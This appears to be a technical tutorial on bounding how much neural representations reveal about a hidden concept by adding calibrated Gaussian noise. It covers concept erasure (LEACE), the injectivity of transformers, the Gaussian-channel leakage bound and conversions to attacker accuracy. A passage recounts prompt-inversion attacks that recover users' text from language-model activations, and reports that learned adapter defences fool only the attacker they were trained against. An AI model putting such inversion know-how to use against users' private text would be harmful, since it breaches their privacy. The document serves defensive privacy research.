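# Adding calibrated noise to neural activations to bound how much they reveal about a concept

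## Why a deterministic representation is hard to certify, and what noise changes

A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. The list of d activations at a chosen layer is the network's *representation* of that input, written H. People use representations away from where they were computed. For example, a hospital can share embeddings of its scans instead of the scans themselves, and a phone can run the first layers of a language model and send the activations to a server that runs the rest. But a representation usually contains more information than its recipient needs. An embedding that helps to predict someone's profession tends to reveal that person's gender too.

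We can prove little about a representation without noise. One remedy is to add Gaussian noise N of known size to the representation H before anyone else sees it. H + N is then the output of a noisy communication channel, and information theory gives an upper limit on how much any observer can learn from it about the hidden property, whatever method they use.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to hide gender in embeddings of Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. In a simplified version, a text encoder maps each biography to a vector H of, say, 768 activations. The *concept label* Z is 1 if the biography describes a woman and 0 if it describes a man, and the share p of biographies with Z = 1 is exactly one half. The *task label* Y is the person's profession, which the recipient has a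 legitimate reason to predict. A *probe* is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict Z from H.

Before seeing H, an observer's uncertainty about Z is the binary entropy h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). For the balanced label this is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. An ideal observer who has seen H holds a probability q(H) = P(Z = 1 | H), with uncertainty h(q(H)). The *mutual information* is the average drop:

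I(Z; H) = h(p) − E[h(q(H))].

The mutual information I(Z; H) is zero exactly when H and Z are independent, and it reaches h(p), the entropy of Z, when H determines Z. By the *data processing inequality*, no computation on H can increase it, so I(Z; g(H)) ≤ I(Z; H) for any function g. A probe's guess and every later layer of the network are such functions of H. The inequality also applies to the noised activations H + N, so a proven upper limit on I(Z; H + N), called a *leakage bound*, holds for every attacker who sees only H + N.

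"Concept leakage" here means recoverable information about a label that someone wants hidden. The phrase has another meaning in work on concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then predict the task label from those concepts alone. In that work, leakage is a fault in which the concept scores carry extra information about the task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as task accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) measures it as a predicted concept's surplus information about the task label.

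### What a failed probe shows

Auditors usually train a probe and check that it does no better than chance. A probe that beats chance is good evidence of leakage, because its cross-entropy loss L on new data cannot fall below E[h(q(H))], and so I(Z; H) ≥ h(p) − L. But this is only a lower bound, however many probes the auditor trains. A probe that has learned nothing has L = h(p), which gives I(Z; H) ≥ 0, and this is true of any representation. The auditor cannot tell whether the information is absent or the probe was too simple, trained on too few examples or badly optimised.

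LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the best-understood way of making a probe fail. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of Z beats a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the classes have the same mean representation. Half of the proof is short. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every point with its class mean never raises a linear predictor's average loss, and if the class means are equal, the predictor then outputs a constant. LEACE makes the means equal using the affine edit that moves the representations least in mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the label (only one if the label is binary), and undoes the rescaling. The guarantee covers only linear predictors. If the women's embeddings formed a ring around the men's, the class means would already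 be equal and LEACE would change nothing, but a probe that measured distance from the centre would be right every time.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much LEACE leaves behind in embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image encoders, over 85 pairs of a hidden attribute and a task attribute. They scored attackers by AUROC, the chance that an attacker ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe that they trained and scored on the eraser's own fitting data got exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires, so an auditor who ran only that test would have passed all of these embeddings. On photographs of new people, a linear attacker reached 0.538 to 0.554, because means that agree exactly in one sample agree only roughly in the next. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

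The guarantee also applies only to one vector at one place in the network. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE at the output of one block cut a linear probe's held-out R² (the share of variance the probe explains) from 0.903 to zero. After the next attention sub-layer, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The guarantee covered the average of the token activations, but attention works on the tokens separately. By the data processing inequality, the attention sub-layer could not have created the information, so the individual tokens must still have held it after the erasure.

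Erasers that target nonlinear probes do better in tests, but Akbari and colleagues found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the attribute after several earlier erasers of this kind, including methods that fine-tune the whole language model. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) say these methods leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or merely harder to recover. Their own autoencoder comes with a theorem, but it assumes what an auditor would like to establish, that the erased representation is independent of the concept across the whole population. Finite training does not guarantee this independence.

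### Deterministic edits that remove nothing

Some edits cannot remove any information, however thoroughly they defeat a given probe. Let φ be a deterministic map that is *injective*, meaning that it never sends two different points to the same place, and let φ⁻¹ undo it on its range. Because φ(H) is a function of H, the data processing inequality gives I(Z; φ(H)) ≤ I(Z; H). Because H = φ⁻¹(φ(H)) is in turn a function of φ(H), it also gives I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; φ(H)). So

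I(Z; φ(H)) = I(Z; H).

Even encryption with a fixed key is such a map. Reversing it may be hopeless in practice, but mutual information does not depend on how hard a computation is. Mutual information is therefore a demanding standard, and a bound on it requires no assumption about the attacker's computing power.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to fair representation learning, which trains networks to strip out sensitive attributes. It shows that in a deterministic network with injective activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, every layer holds as much information about the attribute as the input did. (The weight matrices must not merge inputs either; with finitely many inputs, randomly drawn weights almost never do, even when a layer is narrower than the one before.) The paper also lists three exceptions. ReLU is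 not injective, because it sends all negative numbers to zero. Rounding on a computer makes a saturated sigmoid lose information. The theorem also does not apply to networks with randomness.

The premise of injectivity almost always holds for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer with smooth activation functions and randomly drawn initial weights maps different prompts to different last-token states with probability one, and that any finite number of gradient-descent steps preserves this. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Deliberate choices can break injectivity, such as quantizing the weights or giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact text from the hidden states at every position in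 one layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed state. Efficient recovery from the last state alone remained an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that for GPT-2 there is one correct answer, and the difficulty lies in computing it. So for the biographies, H contains exactly as much information about gender as the text does, which is normally the full bit if the text contains "she".

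What this does to a defence is plainest in a study of prompt inversion, the reconstruction of a user's text from intermediate activations. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, considered a device that runs the first four layers of LLaMA-2 or Mistral and sends the result to a curious server. A common kind of defence adds a learned correction δ(h) to each activation vector h. Their theorem on such residual edits is the invariance above, applied to φ(h) = h + δ(h), together with a condition that is easy to state. Suppose δ is Lipschitz with constant L < 1, so that it changes by less than its input does. Then for any two activation vectors

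‖φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)‖ ≥ (1 − L) ‖h₁ − h₂‖ > 0,

and φ is injective. They argue that small initial weights and bounded corrections put the usual adapters in this regime. Not every residual edit falls under the theorem: δ(h) = −h wipes out everything, and a linear edit that flattens some direction, as LEACE does, can lose what lay along it.

The experiment confirmed this. While the residual adapters trained against an attacker, that attacker's accuracy at recovering tokens fell to about 50%. A new attacker, trained from scratch on the same protected activations, recovered more than 85%, which is about what the same kind of attacker recovered from LLaMA-2-7B with no defence (85% to 95%, depending on the dataset). The adapters had learned to confuse only the attacker they trained against. The paper gives the 50% and 85% figures as round numbers, with no breakdown by model or dataset, but the gap between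 them is very large.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues conclude that an edit must compress, and they replace the activation with the output of a narrow bottleneck. Fresh attackers did worse against it, but the bottleneck is a weak certificate because the accompanying bound allows r·log(2B/ε) bits per token, for r coordinates between −B and B at precision ε. With r = 256 and only one bit per coordinate, that is 256 bits, while naming one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15. A map into fewer dimensions can also remain injective on the finite set of texts that people send. They acknowledge that independent random noise can strictly lower the information, but they object that it makes a model's outputs irreproducible.

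### Information about the input and information about the label

Much of the theoretical literature concerns I(X; H), the information that the representation H carries about the entire input X. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, this is typically infinite, because if H determines X, reading H to more decimal places always gives X to more decimal places. Text has a finite number of possible inputs, so for an injective network I(X; H) equals the entropy of the text, and training does not change it. An early claim that networks gradually compress their inputs during training relied on sorting activations into bins. Later critics, as Cerrato and colleagues recount, attributed the measured compression to artifacts of the binning. In networks with internal noise, I(X; H) is finite and can change during training.

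I(Z; H) is well defined and can never exceed the entropy of the label, here ln 2, but data can't give a useful upper bound on it without further assumptions. Suppose that the first coordinate of H is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that this interval is divided into M equal stripes, and that a coin toss has given each stripe a fixed label, 0 or 1. Someone who knows the pattern can determine Z from H without error, so I(Z; H) is very close to ln 2. An auditor who doesn't know the pattern draws n labelled examples. The chance that any two fall in the same stripe is at most n²/(2M), which is one in 20,000 for 10,000 examples and 10¹² stripes. If no two do, the labels look exactly like n fresh coin tosses, as they would if Z were independent of H, so no statistic can distinguish the two cases. An upper confidence limit that is valid for every possible H must therefore be near ln 2 even when the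 true information is zero.

Statisticians have proved similar results for the probability q(H) itself. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that when the features are continuous and the label is binary, the width of any assumption-free confidence interval for that probability stays above a fixed minimum, however large the sample. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the intervals can become narrow only if the features take far fewer than n² distinct values, the same threshold as in the stripes example. Even a simple relationship between features and label can be undetectable. According to *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018), if the number of samples is a small enough multiple of the dimension and nothing is known about the data's covariance, no test reliably distinguishes random labels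 from labels that a single hyperplane determines.

These results are separate from a better-known limit on lower bounds. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no assumption-free lower bound from N samples can certify more than about ln N nats. That limit matters for I(X; H), which may be very large, but it is no obstacle for a binary label, which has at most 0.693 nats to certify. For Z, the only difficulty is certifying an upper bound.

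Adding Gaussian noise N to the first coordinate removes the fine structure. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of a thousand stripe widths, which is one billionth of the coordinate's range. An observer of the noisy value can no longer tell which stripe it came from, so the probability that Z = 1 given that value becomes an average over thousands of coin tosses and is always close to one half. The information about Z drops from 0.693 nats to roughly 0.00014, and the best possible attacker is right about 50.7% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the stripe pattern.

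This is provable because the system's designer drew the noise and knows its distribution exactly. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) shows that without some limit on how sharply a density can vary, no finite sample gives a confidence bound on its entropy or on mutual information, and that this limit must come from outside the sample. The paper also notes that the density of a variable plus Gaussian noise always satisfies such a limit, with a constant that depends only on the noise variance. Adding Gaussian noise N to the representation H therefore guarantees a condition that would otherwise be an untestable assumption about H.

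The estimator for which Pichler and colleagues prove their guarantee needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes it infeasible at 768 dimensions. Noise also hides only details smaller than the noise itself. Whether each of 40 coordinates is high or low gives about 10¹² combinations, so a label encoded in them could go undetected with 10,000 samples, and noise much smaller than the spread of those coordinates would leave the combinations readable. The noise therefore has to be large relative to the signal. Practical leakage bounds use a capacity formula for the Gaussian channel, with a few measurable quantities as inputs, such as the variance of the concept signal.

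### From nats to an attacker's accuracy

A bound in nats means little to someone deciding whether to release a set of embeddings. For the balanced binary label, converting it into a bound on an attacker's error probability takes three steps. Let I = I(Z; H + N), and let e be the probability that an attacker who sees H + N guesses Z wrong.

1. By the data processing inequality, the guess carries at most I nats about Z, so at least ln 2 − I nats of uncertainty remain once the guess is known.
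2. The uncertainty that remains about a binary label, given a guess with error rate e, is at most h(e). This is the binary case of Fano's inequality. Hence h(e) ≥ ln 2 − I.
3. Write the accuracy 1 − e as 1/2 + t. The entropy then satisfies h(1/2 + t) ≤ ln 2 − 2t², so 2t² ≤ I.

The result is

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √(I/2).

| Leakage bound (nats) | In bits | Limit from 1/2 + √(I/2) | Limit from h(e) ≥ ln 2 − I |
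|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 100% | 95.2% |

The limit on an attacker's advantage over chance scales with the square root of the leakage bound, so tightening that limit requires a much larger reduction in leakage. Holding every attacker to 55% accuracy takes a leakage bound of 0.005 nats, and holding them to 51% takes 0.0002 nats, twenty-five times less. At 0.5 nats the simple formula no longer limits accuracy at all, though the entropy inequality behind it still does.

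If the label is unbalanced, the limit is max(p, 1 − p) + √(I/2). The first term is the accuracy an attacker gets by always guessing the more common class. The second comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the joint distribution of label and guess can be from independence. The same reasoning works for more than two classes if the first term is the share of the largest class.

For M equally common classes Fano's inequality reads

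h(e) + e ln(M − 1) ≥ ln M − I.

With ten classes and I = 0.01 nats, Fano's inequality limits accuracy to 14.5%, against 10% for guessing. A common simpler version, accuracy ≤ (I + ln 2)/ln M, permits 30.5% in the same case, and with two classes it sets no limit. Noorbakhsh and colleagues use this version for whole prompts and for single tokens, where M is large enough to make it informative. The bound is still loose. For a 32,000-token vocabulary, it allows 6.7% accuracy at zero information, against 0.003% for random guessing. It also assumes that all tokens are equally likely, but in real text an attacker can do better than random guessing by always choosing a common word.

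All these limits assume that the attacker sees only H + N. An attacker with side knowledge can learn much more about Z. In an extreme case given by He and colleagues, Y and Z are independent fair coin tosses, and the released value is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The release alone reveals nothing about Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work Z out. They found a milder form in chest X-ray embeddings after LEACE, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the hidden attribute was the presence of a chest tube. An attacker who also had the diagnosis predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. If the recipient will know Y, the quantity to bound is I(Z; H + N | Y), the information H + N carries about Z among people with the same task label.

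## Networks with noise built into every layer

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to networks' activations to test the claim that networks compress their inputs during training, not to protect privacy. That test requires a network in which I(X; H), the mutual information between input and activations, can change. Their framework also applies to hidden concepts because every layer is a noisy channel whose noise the designer knows.

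Each hidden layer applies an ordinary function f (weights, biases and an activation function) to the noisy output of the layer before it, and then adds fresh noise:

T_ℓ = H_ℓ + N_ℓ, where H_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_{ℓ−1}).

Here T₀ is the input X, and N_ℓ is independent Gaussian noise with variance β² for every neuron. Only the final output has no added noise. Most of their networks use tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and β is usually between 0.005 and 0.1. Each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality, information about a concept label Z cannot increase from one layer to the next.

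Goldfeld and colleagues require the noise to be intrinsic, meaning that the network computes with the noisy values. Otherwise the mutual information would describe a different system. They also require the noise to be isotropic, with equal variance in every direction, so that the quantity they measure is comparable to the one in earlier studies, which sorted each neuron's activation into equal bins. Isotropy matters for explaining those studies, but a designer who wants to hide one concept can drop it.

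They considered it most important that the noisy network stay close to the networks people use, since otherwise we could learn little about those networks by studying it. To check this, they trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from the same initial weights with different amounts of noise. Noise up to β = 0.1 hardly changed the number of errors, and the internal representations pointed in directions similar to those of the noiseless network. The similarity fell as β grew. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, object that practitioners rarely use networks with additive noise, which limits how far the analysis applies to ordinary ones. This is a fair objection to a theory of how networks learn, but it has less force against a privacy measure, because a designer can choose to add the noise.

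### Which points the noise leaves distinct

A communications engineer would call the possible values of H a constellation, which is a set of points. The sender transmits one of the points, and the receiver sees it blurred by noise. The receiver can distinguish two points that are many noise widths apart, but can do little better than guess when they are much closer than one noise width. If the clusters of points that the receiver can distinguish are equally common, the information that gets through is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters.

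Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron, T = tanh(wx + b) + N, with β = 0.01. Its four possible inputs are −3, −1 and 1, which belong to one class, and 3, which belongs to the other. Training starts at w = 0 and increases w, while the bias stays near −2.3w, so the steep part of the tanh curve falls between 1 and 3. The table shows the neuron as w increases, with the four inputs equally likely. In the last column, the sign of x is the concept to be hidden.

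| Weight w | Output before noise for x = −3, −1, 1, 3 | Distinct clusters | I(X; T), nats | I(class; T), nats | I(sign of x; T), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.920, −0.757, −0.371, 0.207 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.997, 0.941 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

At first all four points coincide and the output carries no information about the input. The points then spread out until the receiver can identify every input. As w grows further, the flat end of the tanh curve squeezes the three points of the larger class together, and I(X; T) falls each time one of them comes within the noise width of its neighbours. The information about the class stays at its maximum of 0.56 nats during this stage, because the point for x = 3 remains far from the others.

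The sign of x remains fully readable until the last merger, which puts the input 1 in the same cluster as −1 and −3. Even then, the best attacker is right about 75% of the time, because the class is still visible and is correlated with the sign. Clustering hides differences within a class, but not what the class reveals about a concept.

With much larger noise, the three points of the same class are indistinguishable at any weight, so I(X; T) only rises during training, as the two classes move apart. The fall in information therefore depends on the noise level as well as on the clustering.

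Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network that sorts 12-dimensional inputs into two classes. Its layers have 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and with tanh activations and β = 0.005 it reached 97% test accuracy. In the three-neuron layer, I(X; T) rose until epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The mutual information began to fall around epoch 80, when points of the same class started to cluster. Saturating neurons later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations.

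Clustering does not reliably hide information. When the same network was trained with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, the tight clusters did not form and the fall in information almost disappeared, yet the network still reached 98% test accuracy. In a noiseless convolutional network for MNIST, nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern of activations when only their signs were kept. With many neurons, two inputs that match on most of them can still differ on the rest.

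### Estimating the information from samples

We can compute the mutual information directly for one neuron and four inputs. In a real network the distribution of H is unknown, so Goldfeld and colleagues estimate the information from samples. Their method uses the *differential entropy* of the noisy layer, a measure of how spread out a continuous variable is. It is defined as ent(T) = −E[ln g(T)], where g is the probability density of T. They estimate this entropy in three steps.

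1. Run n inputs through the network, with the noise on in all earlier layers, and record what the chosen layer computes before its own noise. This gives n vectors h₁, …, hₙ.
2. Place a Gaussian with variance β² on each recorded vector and average them. The result, ĝ(t) = (1/n) Σ φ(t − hᵢ), where φ is the density of the noise, approximates the density of T.
3. Compute the entropy of this Gaussian mixture by Monte Carlo, since it has no closed formula. Pick a recorded vector, add freshly drawn noise, evaluate −ln ĝ at the resulting point, and average over many draws.

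The known noise helps in step 2 because it gives the exact shape of every bump in the density g, so only the positions of the centres come from data. A general-purpose estimator would have to learn the whole shape of g from noisy points. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), the companion paper that supplies the statistical theory, shows that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension. It cites a rate of roughly n^(−1/d) for a general method based on density estimation when the dimension d is large. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes four times as many samples with the paper's method, but about a thousand times as many with the general one.

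The Monte Carlo step adds little error. For activations between −1 and 1, its mean squared error is at most 2d(2 + β²)/(β²nm), where m is the number of noise draws per centre. With 10 neurons, β = 0.1, 10,000 centres and 1,000 draws per centre, the typical error is at most 0.02 nats.

Goldfeld and colleagues compute I(X; T) as ent(T) minus the average entropy of T given the input. For the second term, they run each input many times with different noise, build a mixture from those runs, and compute the mixture's entropy in the same way, a procedure they call *sample propagation*. The first layer has no noise before it, so its entropy given the input is exactly that of the added Gaussian, (d/2) ln(2πeβ²).

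A concept label needs fewer mixtures. Sort the recorded vectors by label and build one mixture for each class. Then

I(Z; T) = ent(T) − p · ent(T | Z = 1) − (1 − p) · ent(T | Z = 0),

which is the entropy of the whole mixture minus the average entropy of the class mixtures. If the two class mixtures are identical, the difference is zero. If they don't overlap at all, it equals the full entropy of the label. The companion paper states this formula for the task label, but the derivation works for any label with finitely many values. For the biographies, it would take one mixture for all the embeddings, one for the women's and one for the men's.

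### How many samples the guarantee needs

For activations bounded by 1, with n inputs and n noisy runs of each, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the expected error of their estimate of I(X; T) is at most

(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/β²)) / (4√n),

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and c is a constant greater than 1. More samples shrink the error slowly, while every additional neuron multiplies the main term by c.

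The bound already required an impractical number of samples for the 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network. To guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the vertical scale of their plot, Goldfeld and colleagues needed 4 billion samples. They reduced the number while checking that the estimate stayed stable, and settled on 4 million. With a thousand times fewer samples, the guaranteed error is about 32 times larger, or 25 nats. The network had only 4,096 possible inputs, so I(X; T) cannot exceed ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, and a 25-nat error bound does not narrow the estimate. Their confidence in the curves therefore rests on the stability check.

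A binary label needs a more accurate estimate, because it carries at most 0.69 nats of information and an error of 0.8 nats would cover the whole range. If the same bound applied to the label, reducing the error to 0.01 nats would take 6,400 times as many samples, about 2.6·10¹³. The bound also limits only the average error over repeated samples. Markov's inequality gives an error limit that holds at least 95% of the time, but that limit is 20 times the average error. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would take another 400 times as many samples, about 10¹⁶. The estimate is a bound on leakage only when this error limit is added to it.

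The companion paper gives a separate bound for labels, which adds up the estimation errors for the whole mixture, the class mixtures and the class shares. For two equally common classes, the entropy terms total about five times the error of a single entropy estimate. If only 5% of inputs have the concept, the total rises to about fourteen times that error, because the mixture for the rare class has few centres.

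Smaller noise makes estimation harder. One explicit bound, looser than the one behind the figure of 4 billion, limits the error in estimating a single entropy to 2^(d+2)√d/(βᵈ√n) when β is below 1. Each additional neuron multiplies this bound by at least 2/β. When β = 0.1, that is a factor of 20, and keeping the bound the same requires at least 400 times as many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues preferred to choose β by performance on held-out data, but they sometimes raised it to make the estimate reliable.

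In the companion paper, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that any method that estimates the entropy of a noisy layer well for every bounded distribution needs a number of samples exponential in d. Their proof uses a result from coding theory: for any fixed noise level, there is a set of activation vectors whose size grows exponentially with d and which a receiver can still tell apart almost without error. If H takes only those values, estimating the entropy of H + N amounts to estimating the entropy of a choice among exponentially many items, which takes nearly as many samples as there are items. The 40 high-or-low coordinates described earlier are a small codebook of this kind. With more noise, the number of samples needed grows more slowly with d, but still exponentially.

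The stability check is also limited because, as Goldfeld and colleagues warn, repeated estimates can agree with one another and still be far from the truth. Suppose a layer has 768 independent activations, each with a standard normal distribution, and the noise has β = 1. Labels are assigned by coin toss, so the true information about the label is zero. In a sample of 10,000, a noisy vector lies at a squared distance of about 768 from its own centre and about 2,304 from any other. Practically all of the mixture's density at that point therefore comes from its own centre, the two class mixtures hardly overlap, and the estimate is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It would be the same with 1,000 samples or a million. For activations between −1 and 1 and β around 0.1, Goldfeld and colleagues calculate that the worst-case bias of an entropy estimate for d neurons becomes negligible only with at least 2^(0.99d)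 samples, or about 10²²⁹ for 768 neurons.

For a label, at least, the bias is upward, which is the cautious direction. Mutual information is a convex function of the class distributions, and each class's estimated mixture is correct on average. By Jensen's inequality, the estimated information is too high on average, provided the sample has the same class shares as the population. An estimate of 0.693 nats would wrongly discourage someone from releasing harmless embeddings, but not lead them to release harmful ones. A particular sample can still give an estimate below the true value by chance, so the user still needs the allowance for error.

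### Noise in the running network and noise in the measurement

A researcher can also record a deterministic network's activations, add Gaussian noise to the recordings and compute I(Z; H + N), but the network itself still passes on H without the noise. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes this mismatch in earlier studies of compression, some of which added noise only to measure the information, while others used bins. In the networks with injective activation functions, the true I(X; H) stayed constant, while the measured value changed with how closely the points clustered relative to the chosen bin or noise width.

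The mismatch is serious when the aim is to hide a concept. By the data processing inequality,

I(Z; H) ≥ I(Z; H + N),

so the measured value is a lower bound on what the running network reveals. It is the same kind of evidence as a failed probe. In the last row of the table, the noisy output contains 0.22 nats about the sign of x. If the neuron runs without noise, it outputs −0.997 for x = 1 and −1.000 for the two negative inputs. Anyone who reads the third decimal place knows the sign every time, which is the full 0.69 nats.

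A leakage bound applies only if the network draws fresh noise every time it runs and gives the observer nothing computed from the activations before the noise is added. Training with noise doesn't provide this bound if the deployed network runs without it. In the MNIST comparison, Goldfeld and colleagues switched the noise off when they tested the networks, so their results show that a network can learn well with small noise, but not how accurate it is when the noise stays on.

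Dropout, a common training method that multiplies activations by random numbers, cannot simply replace calibrated additive noise, even if it stays on in deployment. It usually either keeps each activation or sets it to zero. Adilova and colleagues prove that for continuous inputs this leaves I(X; T) infinite unless the dropout blocks all information, because there is some chance that every activation survives unchanged and the full detail of the input gets through. They also prove that multiplying by continuously distributed noise makes I(X; T) finite, under mild conditions on the inputs and the network. But a finite I(X; T) can still include everything about a binary label. Multiplication leaves a zero activation at zero, and continuous noise almost never turns a non-zero activation into zero. If a ReLU neuron were active for every woman's biography and zero for every man's, its output would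 reveal gender with certainty however large the multiplicative noise, whereas additive noise would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

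## The bound when the concept lies along one direction

Estimating leakage from samples takes more data than is feasible to collect, because the estimators assume almost nothing about how the activations are distributed. With a stronger assumption, two numbers are enough to bound the leakage: the share p of inputs that have the concept, and the distance between the average representations of inputs with and without it.

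The assumption is that the concept moves every representation by the same vector and has no other effect:

H = m + ZΔ + R.

Here m is the mean representation of the inputs with Z = 0. The *concept gap* Δ is the difference between the mean representations of the two classes, and it points along the *concept direction*. The *residual* R is a representation minus its class mean. We assume R is independent of Z, so the representations in both classes have the same distribution around their class means.

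For the biographies, m is the men's average embedding, Δ is the women's average minus the men's, and R is everything else, such as profession and writing style. Requiring R to be independent of gender is a strong assumption. If more of the women are nurses and more of the men are surgeons, R is distributed differently in the two classes, and the bound derived below no longer holds as it stands.

### Reducing the representation to one number

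Now add Gaussian noise N with variance σ² in every direction, independent of both Z and R. Four steps lead to the bound.

1. Suppose that someone hands the attacker the residual R. Extra knowledge cannot reduce what the attacker learns, so I(Z; H + N) ≤ I(Z; H + N, R). Because R is independent of Z, it reveals nothing about Z by itself. Its only use is that the attacker can subtract it, along with the constant m, which leaves ZΔ + N. Hence I(Z; H + N) ≤ I(Z; ZΔ + N).
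2. Rotate the axes so that the first one points along Δ. The noise looks the same after any rotation. On the other axes the attacker now sees only noise, which is independent of Z and of the noise on the first axis. All the information is therefore in one number, S = Z‖Δ‖ + N₁, where N₁ is Gaussian with variance σ².
3. Write the information as a difference of entropies, I(Z; S) = ent(S) − ent(S | Z). For someone who knows Z, only the noise in S is uncertain, so ent(S | Z) = ½ ln(2πeσ²).
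4. The variance of S is p(1−p)‖Δ‖² + σ². Among all variables with a given variance v, the Gaussian has the largest differential entropy, ½ ln(2πev). Hence ent(S) ≤ ½ ln(2πe(p(1−p)‖Δ‖² + σ²)).

Subtracting the two entropies gives

I(Z; H + N) ≤ ½ ln(1 + SNR), where SNR = p(1−p)‖Δ‖²/σ².

The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the variance that the concept causes along its direction, divided by the variance of the noise there. The right-hand side is Shannon's formula for the capacity of a Gaussian channel with limited input power.

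To prove step 4, let g be any density with variance v, and let φ be the Gaussian density with the same mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, ∫ g ln(g/φ), is never negative, so −∫ g ln g ≤ −∫ g ln φ. Since ln φ is quadratic, its average depends only on the mean and variance, which g and φ share. The right-hand side therefore equals the entropy of φ, so the entropy of g is at most that of φ.

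If the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, multiply H + N by Σ^(−1/2). The attacker can undo this multiplication, so it changes no mutual information. It turns the noise into isotropic noise of variance 1 and the gap into Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The same four steps then give the same bound with

SNR = p(1−p) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The inverse matrix matters when the noise is correlated. Suppose the gap lies along one activation, and the noise on that activation and on a second one each has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The attacker can use the second activation to estimate and remove most of the noise on the first, so the SNR is 5.3 times the value calculated from the noise variance along the gap alone.

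### Sizing the noise for a budget

To keep the leakage below a budget of ε nats, set ½ ln(1 + SNR) = ε and solve for the noise:

σ² = p(1−p)‖Δ‖² / (e^{2ε} − 1).

For small budgets, the noise variance is close to p(1−p)‖Δ‖²/(2ε), so halving the budget roughly doubles it. The dimension d does not appear in the formula, but it does affect the total noise, because isotropic noise adds variance σ² to each of the 768 activations. Only the part of the noise along Δ helps hide the concept.

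A designer has to estimate ‖Δ‖ from labelled examples, which is far easier than estimating an entropy in 768 dimensions. Sampling error usually makes the estimate too large. Suppose the activations are independent with variance 1 within each class, the true squared gap is 4, and the designer averages 5,000 embeddings per class. The squared distance between the two averages is then about 4.3, and almost every sample gives a value above 4. The formula would then give about 8% more noise variance than necessary, which is an error on the safe side. With few activations or a small sample, the estimate can fall below the true gap, so the designer should use an upper confidence limit instead.

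If the recipient already knows the task label Y, the designer can apply the derivation separately to people with the same Y. Write p_y for the share of women in profession y and Δ_y for the gap between women and men in that profession. Averaging the bounds over professions, and using the concavity of the logarithm, gives

I(Z; H + N | Y) ≤ ½ ln(1 + E[p_Y(1−p_Y)‖Δ_Y‖²]/σ²).

This version requires R to be independent of Z only within each profession, so a different mix of professions among women and men no longer violates the assumption.

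### A worked example with class means at ±1

Let the two classes be equally common, with means at −1 and +1 along the concept direction. The gap is 2, the variance of the concept signal is ¼ · 2² = 1, and the SNR is 1/σ². The best attacker on the scalar channel guesses the class from the sign of the noisy value. This guess is wrong when the noise moves the value across zero, which happens with probability Q(1/σ), the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/σ. *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes* (Guruswami, 2006) gives the same error probability for this channel.

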